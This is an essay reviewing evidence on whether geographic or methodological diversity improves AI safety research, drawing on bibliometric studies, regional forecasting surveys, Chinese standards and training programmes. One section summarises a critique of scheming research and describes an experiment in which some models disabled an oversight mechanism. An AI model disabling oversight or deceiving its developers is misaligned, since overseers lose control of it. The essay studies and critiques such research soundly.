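Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study written with Serena Oduro, compared 2,182 papers on AI safety with 4,226 on AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Their main question was whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and they found no safety abstract that named a Black community. They also recorded how each paper gathered its evidence:

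| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Automated metrics are scores that a computer calculates, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. A paper can appear in several rows.

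The papers came from a set of 69,290 that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or other machine learning. When in doubt, it chose safety or ethics. A related model then reread the 8,374 papers in those two classes, discarded those where safety or ethics was a side issue, and coded the rest. "Safety" here means work on highly capable systems that could be misaligned, misused or uncontrollable, a much narrower definition than ETO's.

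The papers also concentrated on a few topics. Interpretability, red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) and alignment training accounted for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or methods for controlling a model that might be hostile. Another 21 were about policy and governance.

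Some of the difference in methods probably comes from where the papers appeared. About a third of the ethics papers were at ethics conferences, compared with 3% of the safety papers, and machine-learning conferences tend to favour work with numerical scores. The study also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, where dedicated safety organisations publish much of their work. Silva and Oduro checked many of their labels against a second language model, but they report no such check for the labels in the table above.

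Even if the 94% figure is correct, it wouldn't prove that the field is making mistakes. To learn how a neural network stores information, researchers should look inside it, since surveying its users wouldn't help. The lack of human studies is more worrying for questions that involve people, such as whether a tired supervisor will notice that a model's persuasive answer is wrong.

Silva and Oduro didn't record where authors worked, so their data can't be used to compare countries directly. But the rarest methods are rare enough to limit how much any large country could differ from the others. About 24 of the safety papers studied people. Even if all 24 came from a single country that produced a tenth of the safety papers, only 11% of that country's papers would have studied people, which is about the average for ethics papers. So at these conferences, no country with a large share of the safety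 papers can have relied mainly on human studies. Spreading the same kind of work over more countries would probably not make these methods more common.

### Whether safety and ethics researchers work together

Ethics researchers already use many of the methods that safety papers lack, so collaboration would be an easy way to borrow them, but it seems to be uncommon. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), studied co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of ties between co-authors were within safety or within ethics. With two groups of similar size, chance would put the figure near 50%.

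Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all the keywords it matched, so a paper scored 1 if it matched only safety keywords and 0 if it matched only ethics keywords. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, and left out anyone with only one paper.

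This method builds in some of the separation it finds. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores, which makes them look more alike. Many authors had only a few papers, so one joint paper could make a large difference. It is also unclear how authors with mixed scores, who made up 51% of those analysed, were counted in the 83.1% figure. The published percentages fit a network with only two groups, so the calculation may have left out these authors, who are the most likely to connect the two fields, or assigned them to one of the groups.

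Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors run through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most networks depend heavily on a few well-connected people, and this one seems to depend on them only slightly more.

The two studies also define safety differently. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, but their own system classified only 27% of them that way. It put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. For ethics papers, the two classifications were the same 81% of the time. So the safety researchers in the co-authorship study are mostly people who make ordinary models more robust, and the gap between ethics researchers and people who worry about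 catastrophe could be larger or smaller than the study suggests.

The separation probably does have some drawbacks. Silva and Oduro cite several papers showing that toxic-language filters and some alignment training harm people who write in African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but the papers describe them as ethics problems, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss them.

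Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, funders and university departments, which can keep people apart even in the same city. They propose joint conference tracks with reviewers from both fields, and shared tests that would require a model to both resist attacks and treat groups fairly, neither of which depends on anyone moving.

### What studies of teams have found

If method matters more than identity or place, teams with varied expertise should do better than teams that vary in other ways. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), the largest review of this question, gives the idea very weak support. It combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in many industries, and separated demographic diversity (such as age, gender and nationality), cognitive diversity (mostly level and subject of education, but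 also personality and values) and job-related diversity (mostly role and time in the organisation).

They measured each link as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when diversity and performance are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with diversity. The last column converts *r* into the chance that a team with above-median diversity also performs above the median, assuming both follow a bell curve.

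| Diversity | *r* | Variation explained | Chance of above-median performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | 0.02% | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 0.04% | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 0.18% | 51.3% |
| All kinds, research and development teams | 0.058 | 0.34% | 51.8% |

A manager who chose teams for their varied job backgrounds would therefore do barely better than one who tossed a coin. But these are averages, and diversity may help some teams noticeably and hurt others. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the true correlation lies between about −0.17 and 0.22, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 45% to 57% that the more diverse team does better.

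Some of the findings favour the method-first view. Cognitive and job-related diversity were more strongly linked to performance when tasks were complex, while demographic diversity was not. Wallrich and colleagues think that differences in knowledge help a team, while differences in social identity can cause friction. But diversity of nationality also had a small positive link with performance, which they attribute to people from different countries bringing different knowledge. And when they used only objective measures of performance, such as sales or patents, instead of ratings by colleagues and managers, all three kinds of diversity had correlations of about 0.02, so job-related diversity no longer had an advantage.

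These results are a poor guide to AI safety. Nearly half of them are about management teams, and good performance often means profit rather than accurate beliefs. The review also looks at diversity within teams, but a field could be methodologically diverse even if none of its teams were. For example, a team of economists and a team of engineers could criticise each other's papers. Similarly, a field could be geographically diverse if each team worked in a different city. The review doesn't test location, so it can't show that method matters more than place.

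### Attempts to bring in other fields

A few organisations have tried to widen the field's methods. The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics and pairs them with mentors in AI safety. One of its better-known results came from Adam Shai, a neuroscientist affiliated with the programme, and the physicist Paul Riechers. They used computational mechanics, a theory of prediction developed by physicists, to calculate what geometric pattern should appear inside a small neural network of the kind used in language models. They then trained such a network and found the pattern.

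AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, looks for "neglected approaches", its term for ideas that few safety researchers work on but that might matter a great deal. One of them comes from research on empathy. The company trained language models to have more similar internal activity when processing text about themselves and text about others. The models then gave far fewer deceptive answers in simple test scenarios, though this is weak evidence about how a more capable model would behave in a complicated situation.

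Both results suggest that outsiders can contribute ideas that machine-learning researchers might not have tried. But both rely on measurements of models, so they add new theories without adding the evidence about people and institutions that Silva and Oduro found missing. Nobody seems to have compared what these programmes achieved with what conventional research would have achieved with the same money. AE Studio is also outside the main hubs, so place as well as discipline could have influenced its unusual choices.

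### A critique from another field in the same city

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) is one of the clearest outside critiques of safety research. It covers research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argue that much of this research is too weak to support strong claims either way about whether current models scheme, and they compare it to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

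Those attempts produced some remarkable stories. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But her trainers had raised her like a child, and researchers noted down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it. Nim also seemed to combine signs more or less at random until he got food.

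Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague theories. In one experiment they review, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that they could do it, but it is less clear that they tend to do it without being told to pursue a goal at all costs. A natural control would be to repeat the experiment without that instruction.

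All twelve authors gave the same address, the AI Security Institute in London, so this outside view came from within a hub. Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, and his co-authors include people from computational linguistics, social science and physics. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that was then also based in London, ran the experiment with the oversight mechanism. The critics and the people they criticised worked in the same city, so their difference in training explains their disagreement much better than distance does.

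It isn't the only possible explanation, since the critics also worked for a government and so had less reason than a non-profit to worry about what private funders would think. The ape research also shows that correction can come from insiders. Terrace was a psychologist who had hoped that Nim would one day interpret for him in the jungle, and he changed his mind because he recorded everything and counted.

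### How place can shape method

Defenders of geographic diversity can reply that some methods are more common in some places than in others. A city's universities, employers and public institutions affect which disciplines a safety organisation can easily hire from. The AI Security Institute is in London because the British government is there, and it is close to Oxford and several other large universities. A start-up in San Francisco might never have produced the same critique. The weak association between country and topic in *Whose fairness?* is consistent with this reply.

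Place also matters more for some methods than for others. A researcher studying the internals of an open model will get the same results in Berkeley and Nairobi, but one studying how Kenyan farmers use a chatbot has to find the farmers, speak their languages and earn their trust. Location may seem unimportant in today's safety research partly because so much of it uses evidence that is the same everywhere. If the field studied more people and deployed systems, as the method-first camp recommends, it would have a greater need for researchers in many places.

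A researcher's discipline is also an imperfect guide to how they think. An economist who moves to Berkeley comes under the same pressure to conform as an engineer there. She would still know economics, but she might stop using it to question what her colleagues take for granted.

### Stricter standards for everyone

Another option is to change the rules that researchers work under, whoever they are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code with eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans before running a study, report failures as well as successes, and release their code and data unless doing so would be dangerous. They would match the strength of each claim to the evidence, keep a list of known uncertainties, and have someone try to break any major safety result. The demands would rise with the stakes, so an early idea would need little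 more than a clear label, while a claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet nearly all of the code.

Navaie presents this partly as a way to reduce insularity. If a close-knit group publishes everything an outsider needs to check its work, it matters less that its members know and trust each other. A lottery would select some claims for independent checking, so that labs couldn't choose which of their results were scrutinized. Funders would set aside perhaps 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

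There is only thin evidence that the field needs such rules. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations and none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but the published averages are 0 for red-teaming, 0.75 for learning from human feedback, and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. The rules are also untested, and Navaie calls them a proposal, not a validated intervention.

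The code depends less on diversity than the other remedies do, but it still needs some. Independent verification requires a separate team, and how much that helps depends on whether separate teams make different errors. One version of the eighth principle also calls for audits by people from other disciplines.

Strict rules are better at catching errors in a study than at showing that the researchers chose the wrong question. If two teams run the same bias test and neither has thought of caste, the result will replicate even though the test misses caste bias.

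## Does location predict what researchers believe about AI risk?

Geographic diversity can correct errors shared by researchers in the current hubs only if researchers elsewhere see AI risk differently. The one lasting difference found in surveys is that AI researchers who went to university in Asia expect machines to match humans sooner than those who went to university in North America. But many of those who studied in Asia now work in the West, so the difference may come from their background rather than where they live.

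### The gap in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. It asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. As a group, graduates of Asian universities gave this a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, and graduates of North American universities within 74. The gap was slightly larger between graduates of Chinese universities (28 years) and American universities (76 years).

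Differences in seniority or fame don't explain this gap. After Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, citations, years in the field and question wording, a typical North American forecast was still about 2.9 times as far in the future as a typical Asian one, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.3.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the question. The survey also asked when machines would be able to take over particular jobs, and then all jobs. These are the median answers, in years from 2016:

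| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All jobs | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian and North American graduates almost agreed on when AI could replace truck drivers, but their forecasts for all jobs were 64 years apart. Forecasters can look at the self-driving vehicles already on the road, but they have very little evidence about a date a century away. Background assumptions probably matter most where evidence is scarce, as Longino's argument implies.

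Some of the gap may also be noise. Asian graduates predicted that all jobs would be automated five years before AI research would be, even though AI research is one of those jobs. Only 97 people answered the question about all jobs, and perhaps 30 of them had studied in Asia.

### Whether the gap has lasted

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that Asian graduates expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than North American graduates in all three surveys.

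The gap may have narrowed, but the published figures aren't enough to tell by how much. In 2023, Asian graduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, while the 44-year gap from 2016 was with North Americans alone. European forecasts in 2016 were between the other two, so including them would have made that gap smaller. Everyone's forecasts have also become shorter, which leaves less room for a gap, though 11 years is still a large difference when the overall forecast is 24 years.

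The difference between regions is smaller than the effect of question wording. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, while others gave the chance for particular years. The first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. A difference between regions could therefore partly reflect how people read the question or handle probabilities.

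Regional differences in concern are less consistent. In the 2023 survey, Asian graduates gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, compared with 5% among North American and European graduates. On a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, Asian and North American graduates both gave a median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and Asian graduates gave a higher chance of an extremely good one (15% compared with 10%). Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

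It is too early to know which group's forecasts were better. By 2023, the field's forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2047, almost exactly what Asian graduates had expected in 2016. Researchers might have revised their forecasts sooner if they had given the Asian graduates' views more weight. But forecasts of when AI could do retail sales work moved to a later date after 2016, further from the Asian graduates' answer.

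These surveys cover people who publish on machine learning, and none was designed to study AI safety researchers. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A North American graduate in the sample could easily be a computer-vision researcher in Atlanta who has never met anyone from a safety organisation. The people in Berkeley and London whom the critics worry about are too few to affect the regional figures much.

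### Who answers, and where they live

All three AI Impacts surveys classified people by where they studied as undergraduates. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that many of their Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia.

In another survey of AI researchers, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 265 respondents came from Asia but only 98 lived there, so at least 167 of the 265 (63%) lived elsewhere. If the AI Impacts sample is similar, most of its "Asian" forecasts came from people working in North America or Europe.

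The published survey results don't separate Asian graduates who left from those who stayed, which weakens them as evidence for geographic diversity. If a researcher from Beijing keeps her shorter timelines after ten years in California, her colleagues there can already hear her view, and an organisation that wants more people like her can hire them locally. If she instead gradually adopts her colleagues' timelines, only people who stayed in Beijing can offer the different view.

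Surveys that do record residence have reached few people in China. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) drew on a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences. Of the 452 respondents whose residence was known, 209 lived in the United States and 21 in China. With only 21 people, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question can reach 21 percentage points either way, so the survey could detect only a very large difference of opinion.

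The 2023 AI Impacts sample was much larger, at 2,778 people, but it too included only people who publish at leading English-language venues. A Chinese engineer who publishes only in Chinese, or who works for a company that doesn't publish, would not have been invited. One would expect these researchers' views to differ most from those of researchers in the hubs.

The surveys also had low response rates, 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared people who replied in 2023 with people who didn't. They found that researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and that people from industry were much less common among those who replied. A low response rate would create a regional gap only if the people who replied differed from those who didn't in ways that varied by region, for example if worried researchers were keener to reply in Asia than in America.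 The comparison can't rule this out, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply believe.

### Safety priorities in China

China's official documents are more direct evidence of what people there worry about, though they show what the state requires, which may differ from what researchers think. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. They list 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of individual rights come later.

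A safety team in London would be very unlikely to put political content first. Many people there would see some of these rules as harmful, because they help a government control what its citizens read, and AI makes that control easier. This is a difference in values and political interests as well as in threat models, so adding the Chinese list to the Western one wouldn't necessarily make either more accurate.

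Research priorities seem to differ less by location. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that publishes the *State of AI Safety in China* reports, worked with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a risk management framework in 2025. The laboratory then tested models for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and scheming, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and collusion between AI systems. A frontier lab in San Francisco might well test for much the same risks. The TC260 document also covers longer-term dangers, including AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves.

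The best-known Chinese safety work on catastrophic risks doesn't seem to reflect a different view of the problem from work done in other countries. That may be because the problem looks the same wherever people study it, or because researchers in Shanghai read the same papers as researchers elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out less prominent groups, and researchers in China may be reluctant to publish a threat model that would embarrass the government.

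### How people from different cultures judge harm

Differences between countries are easier to find when people judge whether something is harmful. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied people who rate text, images and chatbot conversations for training and testing models. These raters aren't AI safety researchers. Most judged whether material was offensive, hateful or unsafe, and their answers aren't about how an advanced AI system might behave.

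Saakyan and colleagues looked through 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and countries. They grouped the countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The survey's two scales run from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival and security to an emphasis on self-expression.

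In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict the ratings even after the model accounted for the available demographics, such as age, gender and ethnicity. Across all eight, adding cultural zones reduced the unexplained differences in raters' overall strictness by an average of only about 5%. Most of the variation was between individuals from the same zone.

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for "culturally sensitive" items, which raters in exactly one of four cultural groups would probably judge unsafe. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries thought it harmful, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. About 10% of items in most of the datasets were culturally sensitive. A developer who left out the group that considers such an item unsafe could wrongly label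 it safe.

The 10% figure is rough. It drops to about 3% under a stricter threshold, and a group needed only three raters to count. In the three large datasets that included raters from countries with traditional values and an emphasis on survival, those raters alone accounted for about 65% of the sensitive items. They may have noticed harms that others missed, or called more things unsafe in general.

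Where they had a choice, Saakyan and colleagues classified raters by the country where they were born or had lived longest, rather than where they currently lived. They reasoned that a recent immigrant might not have absorbed local values, and they found some support for this choice in tests on three of the datasets. If researchers' views also depend more on where they come from than on where they live now, a developer in London could find many of the missing perspectives among people who already live there.

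The results also suggest where differences among researchers are most likely to matter. Deciding which outputs are harmful depends partly on values, and values differ between countries. Whether a network stores a plan to deceive its developers is a question of fact, and a researcher's upbringing has less obvious bearing on it. Much safety research involves both kinds of judgement, because someone has to choose which harms to test for before anyone can measure them. (The later discussion of blind spots takes up gaps in multilingual testing.)

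### International agreement

Senior researchers from China and the West have publicly agreed on some limits for AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, began in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Stuart Russell, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement proposing "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These include copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power in unauthorised ways, helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its developers.

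The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers research rather than rules. It came out of a conference that April and had contributors from 11 countries. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, and it concentrates on topics where rival companies and countries would all benefit from better knowledge.

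Both documents came from people who wanted to find common ground. An invitation to discuss AI red lines will mostly appeal to scientists who already think there should be some. When participants can't agree on a sentence, they usually drop it or make it vaguer, so the final text doesn't show how much they disagreed. A list of priorities is also easier to accept than a ranking. A researcher who cares only about reliable medical software and one who fears human extinction can both sign a call for better ways to assess risk.

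The AI Impacts surveys have the same problem. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 70% of respondents in 2023 thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. But the survey's definition of safety research covered everything from interpretability to policy on AI's public benefits. Adding work on bias as an example in one version of the question made no detectable difference to the answers. The 70% could include people with very different threat models.

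The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more useful because it had to cover disagreement as well as agreement. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. It summarises evidence on what AI systems can do, which risks they create and how well safeguards work. It also describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. Researchers within Berkeley and within London certainly disagree about this, but the report doesn't sort views by country, so it can't show whether they also differ between places.

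### Independent confirmation or common sources

Agreement between researchers in different countries is stronger evidence when they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose researchers in Beijing and London each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they work independently and reach the same answer, the chance that it is correct rises to 84%. If both took the answer from the same paper, the chance stays at 70%, and it wouldn't rise if a third group in Nairobi also took its answer from that paper.

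On the first reading, researchers with different languages, governments and commercial interests looked at the same technology and saw the same dangers. This reading has some merit, because Chinese and American scientists have few political reasons to agree with each other, and the lasting gap in their timelines shows that they don't simply copy one another's opinions. If Asian graduates expect powerful AI sooner but give similar odds of an extremely bad outcome, they may have reached those odds through somewhat different reasoning.

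Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also draw on similarities between regions, but only to establish what researchers believe. They think that similar answers across regions and question wordings are robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It doesn't follow that the researchers formed those beliefs independently, or that they are right.

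The second reading is that the agreement comes from common sources. The survey respondents all publish at the same few conferences, and shared courses and fellowships may also have made safety specialists' views more alike. The international documents share contributors too. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, helped to plan the Singapore conference and signed the Beijing statement, and Russell was also involved in all three. The three documents are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they would be if they had been produced independently.

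The second reading seems more likely for specific lists of dangers, such as the tests in Shanghai, which resemble earlier Western ones too closely for coincidence. It is less convincing for the broad belief that very capable AI could be dangerous, which people could easily reach independently. Common sources don't make a belief false. Chemists everywhere learn the periodic table from similar textbooks, but their agreement is still strong evidence because so many of them have tested it. Researchers have done far fewer tests of what a highly capable, misaligned system would do.

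### Data that would tell them apart

The simplest improvement would be to ask researchers where they were born, where they studied, where they work now and when they moved. A survey could then compare Chinese graduates in Beijing, Chinese graduates in the Bay Area and American graduates in the Bay Area. Similar answers from the two Chinese groups would suggest that background matters more than place. Similar answers from the two Bay Area groups would suggest that place matters more, although people who move may already have thought differently from those who stayed. Surveying the same people before and after a move would help to settle this.

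A survey could also ask people where they first encountered the arguments that convinced them, and what evidence would change their minds. If researchers in Shanghai and London give the same odds of catastrophe for unrelated reasons, their agreement is closer to independent confirmation than if they cite the same essay. Organisers of international meetings could collect private answers before anyone sees a draft, then publish them by country to show how much of the final agreement existed beforehand.

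The most direct test would compare the forecasting errors of researchers from different regions. The 2023 survey asked about 39 specific tasks, such as building a payment website, and about 250 people gave forecasts for each. Roughly 39% of those who answered the main timeline question and gave a region had studied in Asia, so each task probably has almost 100 forecasts from this group. The 2016 survey had as few as 24 forecasts for some tasks, which is too few to divide by region. As the dates for the 2023 tasks pass, anyone with the regional data could check whether respondents who studied in Asia and those who studied in North America were too early or too late on the same tasks. If they were, combining their forecasts would correct very little, even if the two groups had never read each other's work.

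## Do shared courses, forums and fellowships cancel the effect of distance?

An engineer in Nairobi can now get much of her AI safety training without leaving home, but mostly from the same courses and forums that engineers in London use. This could remove the differences in outlook that geographic diversity is supposed to add. The training is clearly similar in many places, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes people's beliefs similar too, so the evidence has to come from the courses themselves and from experiments on other subjects.

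### The first course

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety and biosecurity. According to its *About us* page, it began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, and has now trained over 10,000 people. That is about nine times the staff of all the dedicated organisations in the 2025 tally. But its technical course page, *Technical AI Safety*, claims only "100s" of alumni working to make AI go well, which is fewer than one in ten of the people it has trained.

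BlueDot's participant totals are not broken down by country, so they don't show how many participants live outside the hubs. BlueDot itself moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, and most of its 20 staff work in those two hubs.

BlueDot's technical course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Each participant reads and writes alone for two or three hours at a time, then spends two hours on Zoom with about eight others and a facilitator. BlueDot groups people by when they are free, so an engineer in Nairobi could easily be in a group with Europeans.

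Someone who joins a local group instead of taking a BlueDot Impact course might still read the same material. TAISI, a group in Toronto, described its alignment readings as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, will consider people for membership if they have completed either BlueDot or about half of the group's own readings. BlueDot encourages some of this copying. Its *Running versions of our courses* includes a sample advert for a student society that follows the BlueDot curriculum.

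People who design new courses also borrow from old ones. In the comments on *How educational courses help build fields*, someone planning a curriculum on agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) considered borrowing heavily from earlier curricula, including ones from MIRI and MATS. Newcomers do have alternatives, such as a textbook from the French centre CeSIA and a graduate course at Harvard, both listed in the course directory *Self study*.

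### What newcomers read

In early 2023, one person, Richard Ngo, compiled and maintained the reading list for the main alignment course. He had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants who already knew some of the readings could substitute others from the list. A larger staff now runs the courses and revises them often.

BlueDot's introductory course is called AGI Strategy, after artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do. The outlines in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* and *AGI Strategy* show that the course's list of threats changed between March and September 2026. The table also includes *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a syllabus by MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

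| Syllabus | Threats named in the outline |
|---|---|
| BlueDot, March 2026 | Concentration of power, gradual loss of human influence, pandemics, collapse of critical infrastructure |
| BlueDot, September 2026 | Loss of control, authoritarianism, biological misuse |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | Power-seeking AI, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, gradual loss of human influence |

The three lists overlap a lot, and none has a heading for discrimination or for harm to people who use less common languages. MAIA's governance session covers tort law and American export controls on China, which make sense for students in Massachusetts. A group in São Paulo that copied the syllabus would learn about American policy options, perhaps in place of Brazil's.

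Many of the best-known readings come from the hubs. In early 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* assigned "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", which Holden Karnofsky wrote while helping to run Open Philanthropy in San Francisco, and "AI-Enabled Coups", by researchers at Forethought in Oxford. An optional part of the unit included a summary of *AI 2027*, a scenario from a group in Berkeley. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) also includes *AI 2027*, along with another piece by Forethought researchers. The two lists therefore shared several authors, though BlueDot has since revised its unit.

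The technical course has a similar tilt. In BlueDot Impact's spring 2026 outline, *Unit 1*, participants studied how one AI company tests for safety, chosen from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four are American or have an American parent company. An engineer in Nairobi might well build her products on a Chinese model she can download for free, but she couldn't choose its developer for this exercise.

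Courses and reading lists include some criticism. The March outline of AGI Strategy had no heading for objections, but the September one has a session called "Examining the objections". 80,000 Hours recommends an essay by Ege Erdil arguing that very powerful AI is probably decades away. The *AI Futurism Reading List* from Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, includes a post accusing Anthropic of backing away from its safety commitments. But Erdil mostly disputes when powerful AI will arrive, and the post about Anthropic assumes that the commitments mattered. A reader could read both without encountering the view that the field has chosen the wrong problems.

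### From a course to a first paper

The next steps are more selective. BlueDot looks for promising people during its courses, introduces them to employers and fellowship organisers, and has awarded $12.6 million in grants. Participants can therefore be informally assessed during a discussion group, even over Zoom. Someone who thinks the readings are badly wrong might keep quiet to protect their career prospects, as a junior researcher in Berkeley might. But BlueDot tells applicants that facilitators will challenge their assumptions, and there is no published evidence that disagreeing hurts anyone's chances.

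Suppose the engineer then applies to ARENA, a bootcamp in London that teaches people to build, train and examine language models. ARENA publishes its exercises, so she could also do them at home. Either way, she learns much the same techniques as other new researchers, and those techniques influence which questions look easy to study. Someone who has spent a month learning to inspect a network's internals will probably think of a project that uses those skills before a survey of hospital staff.

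If she does well, she might win a MATS fellowship in Berkeley or London. MATS planned to take 120 fellows in summer 2026 for 12 weeks of full-time research, with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, and to offer some of them another six months. A mentor usually strongly influences a beginner's first project. The fellowship also moves her to a hub, at least temporarily, and if she takes a job there, the field loses its researcher in Nairobi.

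A researcher in Africa could apply to a fellowship in Cape Town without leaving the continent. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* credits a local group, AI Safety South Africa, with driving the project, together with the University of Cape Town. But the foundation provided research oversight and helped fund the fellowship, as did the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the organisers built on the method of PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits from other disciplines. The fellows worked in a new place, but people elsewhere had partly designed and funded their programme.

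She might publish her first results on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work that the LessWrong team runs. Approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. An author who wants a response has to address what those readers already care about, in terms they recognise. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

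A Transformer reader replied that this picture was unfair because most MATS scholars publish at the main academic conferences. If so, their papers face reviewers who may never have taken a safety course. But reviewers mostly judge how well a paper answers its question, and they can't request papers on ideas that nobody has thought to write about.

To continue after the fellowship, she would probably apply to the same few funders as everyone else. The employers BlueDot lists for its alumni include many organisations in the hubs, such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute, but also the European Commission and the United Nations. BlueDot doesn't give the number of alumni at each.

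### A shared culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field maintains its ideas. They examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They aimed to describe the community in detail, not to compare it with others or survey its members.

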